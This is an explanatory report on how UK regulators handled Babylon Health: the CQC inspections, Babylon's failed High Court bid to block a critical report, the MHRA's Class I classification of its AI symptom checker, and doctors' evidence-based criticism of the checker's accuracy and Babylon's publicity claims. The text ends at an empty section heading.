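# Babylon Health and its UK regulators: CQC inspections, the High Court case and the Class I symptom checker

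## What Babylon sold and which regulator answered for what

Babylon Health was a London company that sold video consultations with doctors and ran an AI symptom checker, a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and returned possible causes and advice on where to seek care. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers, inspects and rates health and social care providers in England, oversaw the consultations. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, oversaw the software. CQC inspectors who visited Babylon in July 2016 expressly excluded the symptom checker from their inspection. Device rules let makers of low-risk software declare their own products compliant and offer them to the public without outside assessment.

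Ali Parsa, a former investment banker and hospital executive, founded Babylon in 2013. Customers paid per consultation or subscribed, which cost £4.99 a month in 2016 according to the trade site Digital Health News. From November 2017 the company also reached large numbers of NHS patients through GP at Hand, a London general practice that used Babylon's app and doctors. The health management journal HSJ reported that the practice held the NHS contract and subcontracted the digital service to Babylon, and that Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, was also a partner in the practice. Babylon joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 and was in serious financial difficulty within a year. According to *Babylon Health*, a profile by the campaign site NHS For Sale, the company closed its US operations and put much of its UK business into administration in August 2023, then sold the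 UK businesses to eMed in September.

### How the CQC judges a provider

A provider comes under the CQC by carrying out a "regulated activity" in England. For online doctors, the main one is the treatment of disease, disorder or injury, according to the law firm Covington's *Online doctors an evolving sector and a developing regulatory landscape* (2017). Babylon was registered for that activity and for "transport services, triage and medical advice provided remotely", according to the CQC's *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd* (2019). Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and from whom.

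The CQC's *Clarification of regulatory methodology* (March 2017) sets out its procedure for online services. A company must register before it starts work, and an inspector visits to check that it has the staff, systems and leadership to meet the law. Later inspections assess whether the service is safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well-led. The team usually gives three to four weeks' notice and spends one day at the provider's main office, talking to staff and examining records. The provider then has ten working days to challenge the facts in the draft report before the CQC publishes it.

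When inspectors find that a provider has breached a regulation, the CQC can issue a requirement notice, which obliges the provider to say how it will comply. Babylon received one after its July 2017 inspection for breaching Regulation 12, which requires providers to give safe care and treatment. The CQC can also attach conditions to a provider's registration, suspend it or cancel it.

The CQC rated hospitals, care homes and NHS general practices on a scale from outstanding to inadequate. In March 2017 it had no legal power to rate online doctors, though it expected to get one. Its inspectors instead decided, under each question, whether the provider was giving care in accordance with the relevant regulations. A clean report from those years means that inspectors found no breach, which is a lower bar than a good rating. In January 2018 the government announced, in *Independent doctors to be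 rated by the Care Quality Commission*, that the ratings scheme would extend to more than 800 further providers, including online doctors. The scheme already covered GP at Hand because it was an NHS general practice.

CQC inspections covered software only where it was involved in a consultation. Under the 2017 method, inspectors could ask what tool a service used to gather a patient's history, who had built it and how the provider kept its clinical content accurate. They could ask similar questions about software that helped doctors reach decisions. Neither set of questions suited a chatbot that a patient used alone, perhaps instead of seeing a doctor. The CQC advised people with concerns about an app to take them to the MHRA. It did not announce until January 2019 that it would start inspecting how providers used triage apps, as Digital Health News reported in *CQC to begin inspecting how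 triage apps affect care*. Even then, its oversight was limited to providers. In a later report on digital triage, also covered by Digital Health News, the CQC noted that technology suppliers do not usually need to register with it, and that the clinical pathways some of them write are an area with "limited assurance or regulation". Babylon was both provider and supplier, so the CQC's oversight covered only part of what its app did.

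### How the MHRA classes software

The MHRA treats software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose. The maker sets this intended purpose through its labelling, instructions and promotion. The MHRA's 2016 guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*, counted adverts, app store descriptions, landing pages and social media as promotion. The agency warned developers to word these carefully, since a simple change of description could decide whether a product was a device. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* (2026) still called intended purpose a core principle of device regulation.

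Under the 2016 guidance, a maker cannot avoid regulation with a general statement such as "this product is not a medical device" if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. Disclaimers remained common. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, entered the details of 100 heart attack patients into eight symptom checkers. All eight produced possible diagnoses, although their terms of use stated that they were not designed to provide diagnosis. The makers of five had nonetheless registered them as medical devices.

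The same guidance explains why the MHRA had no role in the other half of Babylon's business. Software for booking appointments or holding virtual consultations is unlikely to be a medical device if it is purely administrative, and only the medical modules of a multi-module product have to comply with the device rules.

Devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Regulation 7 of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* contains no classification criteria of its own. It refers to Annex IX of *Council Directive 93/42/EEC* (1993), the EU law behind the UK rules, and the version of *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002* in force in June 2026 still does, years after Brexit. For a symptom checker the route through the annex has four steps:

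1. Standalone software counts as an "active" device, the category for devices that run on electricity or another outside source of power.
2. An active device that supplies information for detecting or diagnosing illness is an "active device for diagnosis". Few symptom checkers could escape that description.
3. Rule 10 puts a diagnostic device in Class IIa in three cases: it supplies energy that the body absorbs, it images radioactive tracers inside the body, or its maker intends it "to allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes".
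4. Rule 12 puts all other active devices in Class I.

A chatbot emits no energy and does no imaging, so its class depends on whether it allows "direct diagnosis", a term Annex IX does not define. In *Appendix 1*, its later guidance on symptom checkers, the MHRA applies the term to any disease or condition, although one could read it as covering only vital processes such as breathing and heartbeat. On the MHRA's reading, a device allows direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it gives decisive information for making one, or if its maker claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work.

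The MHRA's 2016 guidance was less exact than Rule 10 itself. It described devices intended for diagnosis as "generally class IIa" and listed "symptom checker" and "triage" among the words that suggest a diagnostic purpose. A developer who read only the guidance might well have expected a Class IIa classification, but the rule left Class I open to any maker who could argue that its product's diagnosis was not direct.

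A device's class determines who judges whether it complies. Devices in both classes must meet the directive's essential requirements on safety and performance, and their makers must carry out a clinical evaluation. For ordinary Class I software, the maker alone judges whether it has met these obligations. It draws up a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets the rules. For Class IIa, an independent organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, must assess compliance before sale. The notified body can also challenge a maker that picks too low a class. Under Regulation 7 a dispute between the two goes to the Secretary of State, but a maker that places its device in Class I has no notified body to challenge that choice.

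A Class I manufacturer does have to register with the MHRA, but registration is not approval. As laid before Parliament in 2002, Regulation 19 required the manufacturer to supply the address of its registered place of business and a description of each category of device, but not test results. Butt told the New Statesman (2018) that the MHRA's part in the system was "a very comprehensive process", even if the manufacturer might have to submit its own materials. The magazine pointed out that Babylon's app and its rivals were in the same class as stethoscopes, bandages and splints, and needed only self-assessment to register.

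The MHRA therefore has most of its influence over a Class I product after it goes on sale. The maker must monitor the device and report serious adverse incidents to the agency, and users can report problems through the Yellow Card website. The MHRA can order a maker to bring a device into line with the rules, or restrict its supply. This works only if somebody recognises that the software went wrong and reports it. A patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a later illness with the advice.

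### One chatbot under three descriptions

A chatbot might ask a man with chest pain about his age, symptoms and medical history, compare his answers with a database of conditions, and reply. Its maker could describe this program in at least three ways.

Calling software "health information" does not exempt it from device law, as its maker might hope. The MHRA considers software that offers only reference information about conditions unlikely to be a device, and software that is not a device needs no class, declaration or registration. Babylon's chatbot does more than that. Under the MHRA's appendix, software that narrows the possible conditions to those matching a user's symptoms, or indicates how likely each one is, may be a device whatever its maker calls it. Digital Health News' *Health apps developers take note* reports that the agency has since added "health information" to the words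 that suggest software is a device. Software described this way can also be Class I. The CQC's *GP at hand* (2019) describes Babylon's symptom checker as an optional tool that "provides health information" and, in the next sentence, as a Class I device.

The status of "triage" software is less clear. In 2016 the word counted towards device status, and the MHRA listed any app that recommends seeking further advice based on what the user has typed in as a possible device. The later appendix still treats "triage" as an indicative word, but it lists software that only signposts the user to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, as unlikely to be a device. If the chatbot is a device and offers no direct diagnosis, Rule 12 puts it in Class I. The harm that bad advice could do hardly affects the classification. Rule 10 has no provision for dangerous triage, even though telling a man who is having a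 heart attack to book a routine appointment could kill him.

A chatbot meets the direct-diagnosis test if it tells a user that he has angina, or if its advertising claims it can diagnose as well as a doctor. It then belongs in Class IIa, and a notified body must assess it before it goes on the market. The threshold is lower for products used by the public than for those used by professionals, and the MHRA considers that even an indicative diagnosis may be enough when the users are lay people. A chatbot that gives the public a short list of likely causes is therefore very close to Class IIa.

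This detail on symptom checkers did not exist when Babylon launched its checker. *UK Regulator Adds Symptom-Checkers To Software/App Guidance* (Brizmohun, 2018) reported that the MHRA added them to its software guidance in June 2018. In 2016, a manufacturer had to rely on the directive, the general guidance and its own judgement.

### The inspection of July 2016

CQC inspectors visited Babylon on 21 July 2016 for one of the first pilot inspections of a company of its kind. The CQC published its method for online providers eight months later. At the time of the visit, Babylon's doctors offered ten-minute consultations between 8am and 8pm every day. Most patients paid, but those of two NHS practices in Southend, Essex, used the service free.

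Babylon met all five standards. In the report on the CQC's page for *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd*, the inspectors found effective systems for recording incidents, well-managed risks and care in line with current guidelines. They suggested two minor improvements: giving the data protection regulator Babylon's new address and checking that handwritten prescriptions reached pharmacies within 72 hours. Parsa told Digital Health News that the company was "proud to have set the bar so high".

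The CQC had little evidence from patients. It had asked Babylon to email its patients and invite them to write directly to the inspectors. Thirteen did, all positively. They were not a neutral sample, because they had chosen Babylon's service and answered its email, and the inspectors could learn little about rare errors from thirteen responses. A year later, a second inspection of the same service led to the Regulation 12 notice.

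The "sole focus" of the CQC's 2016 visit was the online GP consultation service. The inspectors listed what they had left out: home medical kits, a health monitoring app, online psychotherapy, the company's Irish service and a "recently launched symptom checker application". They explained that they left out the Irish service because the CQC's remit covers only regulated activities for people who live in England, but they gave no reason for leaving out the symptom checker.

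## The 2017 inspection and the High Court case

The CQC's inspectors returned to Babylon on 4 July 2017, less than a year after the clean report of 2016. The consultation service now ran 24 hours a day. The inspectors concluded that Babylon was not giving safe and effective care in some areas, and the company asked the High Court to stop the CQC from publishing their report.

### What the inspectors found

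Three findings led to the requirement notice for breach of Regulation 12, according to pharmaphorum's *Online doctor service Babylon tried to gag critical report*. Babylon's doctors did not always take a thorough medical history before prescribing, or follow national guidance. The company did not always share information with a patient's own GP to make sure a prescription was safe. It also had no system for checking that anyone was properly monitoring patients' conditions. These gaps make each other worse, because a doctor on a ten-minute video call knows little about the patient, and a bad prescription may go unnoticed if the patient's GP never hears of it.

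In two cases a Babylon doctor had prescribed a medicine for a use not covered by its licence. This is lawful, but the inspectors found neither the required explanation nor any record that the doctors had told the patients. They also found that GPs had relied on patients' own accounts of their diagnoses. Babylon had no record of blood tests for three patients with thyroid disease. Doctors normally use these tests to confirm and monitor the disease because its symptoms, such as tiredness and weight change, have many other causes.

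Five cases are too few to show how often Babylon's doctors made such errors, and pharmaphorum does not report how many records the inspectors read. The finding on monitoring is stronger because it concerns whether Babylon had a system for checking that patients with long-term conditions were getting their tests, which does not depend on a count.

The rest of the report was mostly positive. Patients told the inspectors that the GPs were polite, put them at ease and listened. The editor of the trade news site Telehealth and Telecare Aware, who summarised the full report in December 2017, called it "highly favorable" in most respects.

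### How the other online doctors did

Babylon was one of 35 companies in a CQC programme that began in November 2016 and covered every provider of online primary care in England. At the first inspections, the CQC found that 86% were not fully meeting the regulations on safety. By February 2018 the figure was 43%, or 15 of the 35 according to the GPs' magazine Pulse. The companies did much better on caring and on responding to people's needs, with 97% and 90% meeting those regulations at the end of the programme. Babylon's report was typical in finding satisfied patients but weak prescribing checks.

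The fall from 86% to 43% reflects re-inspections more than the state of the whole sector. If 86% of 35 companies fell short, that is 30 companies, and 15 of them had fixed their problems by February 2018. Digital Health (2018) counted 16 re-inspections up to that month, while CQC's *Signs of improvement but some concerns remain* (2018) gives a total of 55 inspections, which allows for a few more re-inspections. On either count, most re-inspected companies passed, and most of the 15 still falling short were probably waiting to be re-inspected. Babylon was almost certainly among them, since its next inspection was not until February 2019.

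Some of what the CQC found at other online providers was worse than anything it reported about Babylon. Companies were prescribing large volumes of opioids without talking to the patient's GP, prescribing antibiotics inappropriately and doing too little to protect children. One provider had failed to pass on the details of 400 patients to their GPs, although it had consent. In June 2017 the CQC had found that Push Doctor, a rival video service, was neither safe nor effective. Babylon could fairly say that it was no outlier, but it was harder to argue that the CQC was holding online doctors to an impossible standard, because about five companies met the safety regulations at the first attempt.

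### Babylon's objections

Babylon publicly argued that the CQC did not understand the business it was inspecting. Mobasher Butt, the medical director, said the regulator had made "key errors, both of findings and judgements", and that Babylon had tried to work openly with it to correct them. According to Digital Health's *Babylon Health Services says it has ‘duty’ to point out CQC ‘shortcomings’* (2017), the company also accused the CQC of misunderstanding the rules on sharing patient records. Its statement of 13 December 2017, as summarised by Telehealth and Telecare Aware, cited guidance on data sharing and consent from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. Babylon added that NHS out-of-hours services, private GPs and pharmacists worked under the same limitations.

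The argument about records has some force. A private doctor ordinarily needs a patient's agreement before writing to the patient's NHS GP, so a missing letter may mean only that the patient refused. But the doctor must then decide whether it is safe to prescribe without the GP's knowledge, and can decline. The inspectors had tied their criticism to the safety of the prescription. A patient's refusal also does not explain why Babylon had no system for checking that patients were being properly monitored.

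Babylon went further in private emails to the CQC, which HSJ obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Digital Health's *Babylon threatened to sue CQC, emails reveal* (2018) summarises them. Babylon threatened to sue for damages if the "inaccurate and misleading" report harmed it commercially. It said the inspectors were not qualified to regulate digital health services effectively. It also claimed that the CQC had "an appearance of bias", and named Steve Field, the chief inspector of primary care, who signed the letter introducing the July report.

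Field was an honorary partner at Modality, a GP partnership, and a paid adviser to the Wesleyan Assurance Society. Babylon claimed that both organisations were planning digital services that could compete with its own. It said an informed observer could therefore see "a real possibility of bias" in the report. That is the wording of the legal test for apparent bias, which does not require a complainant to prove that anyone was actually biased.

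In December 2017, a CQC spokesperson responded publicly that the regulator stood by its findings and had a statutory responsibility to tell the public about the quality of services. The statement did not address Field's outside roles, which Babylon had raised only in correspondence.

The dispute came around the time GP at Hand launched. The service opened after the inspection but before the CQC published its report, so Londoners who joined in the first weeks could not know what the inspectors had found.

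### The hearing of 8 December 2017

The Health and Social Care Act 2008 requires the CQC to publish its inspection reports and gives providers no way to appeal against them, so a provider that disputes a report can only complain to the health ombudsman or seek judicial review. In a judicial review, a High Court judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, for instance whether its procedure was fair and its decision rational. The judge does not inspect the service again. The claim goes to a full hearing only if the claimant first gets the court's permission by showing an arguable case.

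That can take months, so a claimant that wants to stop publication also asks for an interim injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are until the court decides the claim. Babylon asked for both. HSJ's *Babylon CQC report published after injunction lifted* indicates that Babylon already had a short-term injunction when the parties came to court on 8 December, so the judge had to decide whether to keep it in force.

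Mr Justice Holgate gave Babylon limited permission, on one ground, to proceed with its judicial review. He refused to continue the injunction, saying that Babylon's case "comes nowhere near the threshold" for one. The CQC published the report the same day. Mr Justice Mostyn set out Holgate's main conclusions five years later in the High Court's judgment in *Hexpress Healthcare Limited, R (on the application of) v Care Quality Commission* (2022).

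Mostyn does not say on which ground Holgate gave permission, but it was probably the independent review of disputed facts, since Holgate agreed with Babylon on that point. The dispute went back to a 2016 case in which the GP company SSP Health complained that the CQC had refused to correct errors in a draft report. The CQC argued that the company's only remedy was to go to court, but Mrs Justice Andrews disagreed. Garden Court Chambers' *Is judicial review an adequate remedy for flawed assessments by regulators?* (2016) recounts that she declared that the CQC must, on request, carry out an independent review when its inspectors keep a finding that is "demonstrably wrong or misleading". The right to a review covered only facts that documents or other hard evidence could settle, not an inspector's professional judgement.

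The CQC then brought in an independent reviewer, who checked the inspectors' answer to a provider's corrections before the provider had seen it. Babylon thought this was too early. It argued that a provider should see the answer first and then be able to ask for a review, in which the reviewer would have the provider's reply. Holgate held that this was what Andrews had intended.

Babylon therefore had a respectable legal point, but it concerned the order of steps in the CQC's procedure, not the safety of Babylon's prescribing. The right to a review that Andrews had declared would have helped with only some of Babylon's complaints. It covered factual questions, such as whether a blood test was on file, but not questions that were largely a matter of judgement, such as whether a doctor had taken a thorough enough history.

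Rebecca Lloyd Jones, the CQC's director of governance and legal services, described the hearing to its board later that month. According to Digital Health's *Babylon Healthcare drops legal challenge against CQC* (2017), she said that the judge had allowed the review on "limited grounds" and had told the court he hoped the case would go no further. She also said that there had been "no change to the substance" of the report. Digital Health later wrote that the CQC had published it with "minor amendments", which is compatible with her account. Holgate's refusal to block the report "as it now stands" suggests that the CQC had already changed some of the wording before he ruled. The three criticisms and the Regulation 12 notice remained.

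Lloyd Jones told the same meeting that Babylon had withdrawn its claim, less than two weeks after the hearing. The company agreed to pay £11,000 towards the CQC's legal costs. The report was already public, so Babylon had little to gain from a trial.

No court ruled on whether the inspectors' findings were right. Holgate decided that one of Babylon's grounds was arguable and that the public could read the report in the meantime. A full hearing might not have settled that question either. In the Hexpress case, Mostyn described factual errors in a CQC report as "essentially immune from further challenge" in court unless the provider proves an error of law or an abuse of power.

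### Why courts rarely stop an inspection report

In a dispute between private parties, a judge considering an interim injunction looks at whether the claimant has an arguable case and which side would suffer more from the wrong temporary order. Babylon might have had a chance on that test, because it had an arguable point and a company cannot easily undo the damage from a bad report once patients have read it.

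Courts apply a much stricter test when a claimant wants to stop a public body from publishing its findings. The claimant must show "most compelling reasons" or exceptional circumstances. Judges have given the examples of fraud or corruption, a regulator pursuing a vendetta, and a report the claimant can show to be "manifestly untrue or riddled with error". The main justification is that Parliament has ordered publication so that people can learn about a service without delay. If every arguable claim could hold up a report until trial, patients would spend months choosing services without it.

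A case six months after Babylon's showed the effect of the stricter test. The retail group Taveta, a former owner of the BHS stores, tried to stop the accountancy regulator from publishing its reasons for penalising BHS's auditors. Taveta complained that the reasons criticised its own people without giving them a fair chance to respond. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary, *Taveta Investments Limited -v- The Financial Reporting Council & Others* (2018), Mr Justice Nicklin accepted that there was a serious issue to try and would have granted the injunction had the dispute been between private parties. He doubted whether the higher threshold for public bodies was justified, but refused the injunction because he regarded the law as settled.

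The Court of Appeal endorsed the strict approach in 2020, when a school tried to hold back a report by the education inspectorate Ofsted. Lord Justice Lindblom said that the reasons for interfering with publication "would have to be very powerful", according to Local Government Lawyer's *School fails in Court of Appeal bid to have Ofsted report quashed*. Claimants occasionally succeed. The education magazine IE Today describes a school that obtained an injunction in 2016, after Ofsted rated it inadequate over a segregation policy that earlier inspectors had not raised.

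A claimant can more easily get an order delaying publication for a few days or weeks. Taveta got a short order on the day it brought its claim, but lost the order later that month. Hexpress, an online prescribing company, went to court in October 2022, the day before the CQC was due to publish a report on it. Holgate, the judge in Babylon's case, ordered the CQC to wait for a hearing, and a month later another judge, Mostyn, refused to extend the delay. Babylon also got a short injunction and later lost it. Such orders let a judge hear the argument before publication makes it pointless, and getting one is little indication of who will win.

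Hexpress did get permission to challenge the evidence behind the report on its service. The inspectors had picked nine of about 60,000 patient records at random, could open only six, and had concerns about five. They rated the service inadequate for safety. Hexpress objected that nobody could judge a company on 0.01% of its records, and Mostyn thought the point arguable.

The objection is statistically weaker than it sounds, because the reliability of a random sample depends far more on its size than on the share of the total it covers. Hexpress's clinical lead said that one in ten NHS prescriptions counts as an error. If only one in ten of Hexpress's records had been faulty, a random sample of six would include five or more faulty ones about once in 18,000 attempts. Six records are enough to suggest a serious problem, but too few to measure its extent.

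Small samples can also miss a problem. Hexpress had done well in earlier inspections and complained that the CQC had not explained why it had changed its view. Mostyn rejected this, reasoning that the earlier samples were equally small and had not revealed the problems. This may also explain why Babylon had a clean report in 2016 and a breach in 2017, although its doctors may also have become less careful as the service grew.

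Hexpress also relied on the point about independent review that Holgate had accepted in Babylon's case. Mostyn disagreed with Holgate. He thought that a provider's first list of corrections should be enough to show whether a fact was wrong, and that a further round would waste time. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2023) replied that the CQC quite often keeps findings despite clear evidence against them, or defends them with new facts that the provider has had no chance to dispute. The Court of Appeal nonetheless sided with the CQC in March 2023, rejecting the point a little over five years after it had given Babylon its only success in court. Keystone Law, whose lawyers acted for Hexpress, reports in *How can I challenge a bad CQC rating?* (2023) that the court held that the CQC need not consider a further reply once it has answered the provider's corrections.

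### A bias claim that succeeded

No court ruled on Babylon's complaint about Field, but Cygnet, which ran psychiatric hospitals, later won a High Court case against the CQC on apparent bias (*Cygnet Health Care Limited v Care Quality Commission*, 2025). One of the CQC's inspectors had been detained in two of Cygnet's hospitals for about five months in 2012 and 2013, and had complained about his care. The CQC's conflict of interest policy required a chief or deputy chief inspector to decide whether he could inspect Cygnet. Nobody referred the decision to them, and from 2019 he took part in a series of Cygnet inspections.

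Richard Kimblin, sitting as a deputy judge, asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. He considered the reports careful and balanced, and at one hospital the inspector had argued for a better rating than his superiors gave. Kimblin still found apparent bias, because the quality of the reports did not outweigh the inspector's history and the CQC's failure to follow its own policy.

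Babylon had a weaker case for bias than Cygnet. The Cygnet inspector had been a patient of the company he was inspecting and did much of the work himself. Field's alleged interest was in two outside organisations that might later compete with Babylon, and his signature on the report does not show how much he shaped its findings. A paid role with a possible competitor still calls for care. Kimblin thought that full disclosure, including to Cygnet, could have dealt with the Cygnet inspector's conflict. If Babylon had gone to trial on bias, much would have depended on what Field had declared and how the CQC had handled it.

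Even if Babylon had won on bias, the CQC's report might not have been removed. Kimblin told the CQC to reconsider its report on one Cygnet hospital, the Acer Clinic in Chesterfield. He left the reports on Bostall House, Blackheath and Harrow in place, because the CQC would very probably have reached much the same conclusions without the inspector. Much of the evidence had come from Cygnet's own records and staff. The most concrete criticisms of Babylon likewise rested on what its own doctors had or had not written in patients' notes.

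## The symptom checker as a Class I device, the first complaints and the 2019 CQC ratings

The CQC's 2017 report dealt with Babylon's doctors. Margaret McCartney, a Glasgow GP, had been pressing Babylon for evidence since March 2017. In April 2018 she noted in the BMJ that the inspectors had not mentioned whether the company's symptom checker was reliable. By then the NHS was piloting a version of it in north London as "NHS 111 powered by Babylon".

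### Small print and publicity

McCartney, in *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested*, quoted the disclaimer in the app's small print that it "does not constitute medical advice, diagnosis, or treatment". GP at Hand's *Terms and Conditions*, last reviewed in October 2024, after Babylon had closed, still describe its digital services as "not designed to diagnose".

In 2017 Babylon's website cited an "independent study" in which the checker gave safe advice 100% of the time, compared with 98% for doctors and 97% for nurses. Hammond (2017), in *Private Eye Medicine Balls 1455 October 6, 2017*, reported McCartney's reply that five of the study's six authors were current or former Babylon employees and the sixth was Parsa, the founder. Actors had played the patients in invented scenarios.

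The website also called the technology "certified as a medical device with the MHRA". The MHRA said it would ask Babylon to change this, since registration was purely administrative.

On 27 June 2018, at a livestreamed event at the Royal College of Physicians in London, Parsa said that Babylon's latest AI could give anyone health advice "on par with top-rated practising clinicians", according to Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs*. The company said the AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam for trainee GPs, where doctors averaged 72%.

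*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the event, was more cautious. It used the word "diagnosis" throughout, but a footnote explained that this was shorthand and was not meant to suggest that the chatbot diagnosed anyone. Another footnote disclosed that Babylon had not yet released the model tested in the paper, so anyone who downloaded the app after reading about the event got an older one.

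### The June 2018 study

The system was a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms linked by probabilities. Medical experts estimated how often each disease causes each symptom, and the frequency of each disease came from population data where available. As a user answered questions, the system updated the probability of each disease and chose the next question expected to be most informative. For each possible recommendation, such as seeing a pharmacist, it combined the probability of each disease with the harm of giving that advice to someone who had it. It chose the option with the least expected harm, with a penalty for excessive caution. Certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms triggered fixed advice regardless of the probabilities.

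For the main test, independent doctors wrote 100 cases. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, and seven locum GPs and the chatbot questioned them. The chatbot listed the right condition in 80.0% of cases. The doctors averaged 83.9%, but ranged from 64.1% to 93.8%. An outside doctor set the range of acceptable advice for each case, and by that standard 97.0% of the chatbot's advice was safe, against 93.1% of the doctors'. The chatbot's advice fell within the acceptable range about as often as the doctors' did, so its safety score did not come simply from sending everyone to hospital.

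The result depended heavily on who was judging. One of Babylon's own GPs rated only 52% of the chatbot's lists of conditions acceptable, compared with at least 76.9% of each human doctor's lists.

Razzaki and colleagues also used 30 cases from an earlier published study of symptom checkers, which they gave to the chatbot and three doctors:

| | Right condition listed first | Right condition in top three |
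|---|---|---|
| Babylon's system | 70.0% | 96.7% |
| Doctors (average) | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The doctors did better on the first measure and the chatbot on the second, each time by fewer than two cases out of 30. A system that gets 21 of 30 cases right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%, so these figures cannot show which was better.

The exam result was even weaker evidence. The chatbot had the right condition in its top three for 13 of 15 questions from one part of the exam and 27 of 36 from another. The headline 81% appears to be the average of the two success rates. The 72% was for the whole exam, which tests far more than naming a condition. The paper describes it as the average pass mark, not the average score.

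Martin Marshall, vice-chair of the Royal College of GPs, called the comparison "dubious". In HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018), he objected that the questions came from revision materials, which might not represent the real exam. The exam also tests how doctors communicate and make decisions. Marshall also predicted that no algorithm would ever do what a GP does, which Babylon's study neither supported nor refuted.

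### What written cases leave out

Written cases are useful because every participant sees the same patient, the right answer is known, and researchers can include rare diseases that would turn up only in a very large trial. These cases may have understated Babylon's performance, because its results improved when the researchers gave common diseases more weight. However, the researchers warned that a few cases dominated that calculation.

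Such cases leave out ordinary users, who may not know which details matter or what to call them, as a GP playing a patient does. A frightened man with chest pain may type "indigestion". Each case in the main test also had a single cause, taken from the list of conditions the system covered, so the study could not show how the chatbot would respond to conditions outside that list. The list left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses, though Babylon was already offering parents a children's symptom checker. When McCartney asked for the evidence behind that checker, the company told her it would not respond.

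Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics in Sydney, published a detailed critique two days after the event. In *Paper Review*, Coiera (2018) noted that the study included no statistical tests and that one participant, Doctor B, had done far worse than the others while seeing more cases. Without Doctor B, the human average beats the chatbot on every measure of diagnosis, though by only 0.3 percentage points on the share of listed conditions that were right. The chatbot still leads on safe triage, at 97.0% to 93.7%. Babylon replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients. Both points are fair, and a comparison whose result can depend on one doctor is too small to support a claim about doctors in general.

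Coiera exaggerated in likening the study to testing a system on its own training data. Razzaki and colleagues stated that they had kept the test cases separate. The chatbot had information about the diseases in advance, but it had not been given the test cases.

In November 2018 Coiera and two British-based researchers wrote to The Lancet about the system. In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) found no convincing evidence that it could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation" and thought it "might perform significantly worse". Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) that the company had not meant to claim superiority in natural settings and was already working on a larger study with real patients. His reply is a reasonable defence of Babylon's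 paper, but not of Parsa's publicity.

Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020) published a peer-reviewed version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. They reported the same June 2018 experiment without the exam comparison and still called for studies with real patients.

### The complaints of 2017 to 2019

The most persistent critic was David Watkins, an NHS cancer consultant who posted on Twitter as @DrMurphy11 and did not reveal his name until 2020. He told Pulse that he first raised concerns in 2017. By May 2018 he considered the problems "critical", because the checker was missing red-flag symptoms. He said he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, but nobody acknowledged the request. Around the time of the London event, MobiHealthNews reported, he posted a thread of 44 tweets with videos of the chatbot reaching questionable conclusions.

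In July 2018 the Financial Times reported that the MHRA had questioned Babylon after a doctor complained that its checker had not recognised the symptoms of a heart attack or of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can travel to the lungs. Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints* recounts a test the newspaper then ran itself, using the case of a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. The checker's result was that nine out of ten people with similar symptoms were likely to be having a panic attack, with no mention of a heart attack. The NHS website's page on chest pain advised people with the same symptoms to call an ambulance.

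Babylon replied that results could vary if the user selected a different symptom. It also said the complaint came from someone with "potentially vested interests", which the doctor denied. Neither reply explains why a checker with rules for red-flag symptoms would miss this combination.

Critics choose such tests to expose faults, so a handful cannot show how often the checker was wrong. But a single failure matters more in software than in a doctor, because the program will probably repeat it for everyone who enters the same answers until somebody corrects it.

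The checker could also be too cautious. Forsdick (2018), in *Could an app replace your GP?*, reported that it told testers to call 999 when they entered the symptoms of a panic attack from the NHS website. The advice is defensible because a panic attack can feel like a heart attack, but McCartney argued that false alarms harm other patients by lengthening waits. The British Journal of General Practice essay *Bad bots* (2019) said the software might send for an ambulance over a dry cough yet miss a classic heart attack.

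The MHRA told the Financial Times that it could not comment on specific companies, but that it regularly monitored products on the market and stayed in contact with manufacturers. In the same report, Babylon said the agency had confirmed that the company was not under formal investigation. Another news report, excerpted by the aggregator MacSurfer, attributes that statement to the MHRA itself. The agency had nonetheless asked questions, and it did not publicly declare the checker safe. According to All Global News, Watkins later wrote that the MHRA had itself alerted Babylon to two safety incidents in May 2018.

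Watkins went back to the MHRA in February 2019. That September he published another chest-pain test, described in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. For a 59-year-old female smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea, the checker suggested a panic attack or depression. For a man with the same profile, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to A&E or calling an ambulance.

The design of the 2018 system may explain this. It showed users only conditions that passed a threshold combining probability and severity. If heart attacks are less common among women of that age, the same symptoms could put a heart attack above the threshold for a man and below it for a woman. A lower probability does not make it safe to leave a heart attack off the list. Babylon acknowledged that bias in healthcare was an issue but defended the checker's performance.

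In early 2017, after a complaint from McCartney, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) told Babylon to stop claiming to have the "world's best doctors" and the "world's most advanced AI". By July 2018 the ASA had informally resolved five complaints about the company.

In October 2018, the ASA issued a formal ruling on adverts for GP at Hand that promised an NHS GP "in minutes". Eight people had complained, and the ASA upheld all three of their objections. The adverts did not make clear that patients had to leave their existing GP, or that they had to live or work near one of five London surgeries, and registration could take a week or more. The ruling did not concern the accuracy of the AI, although critics sometimes cited it alongside complaints about accuracy.

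### Was Class I the wrong class?

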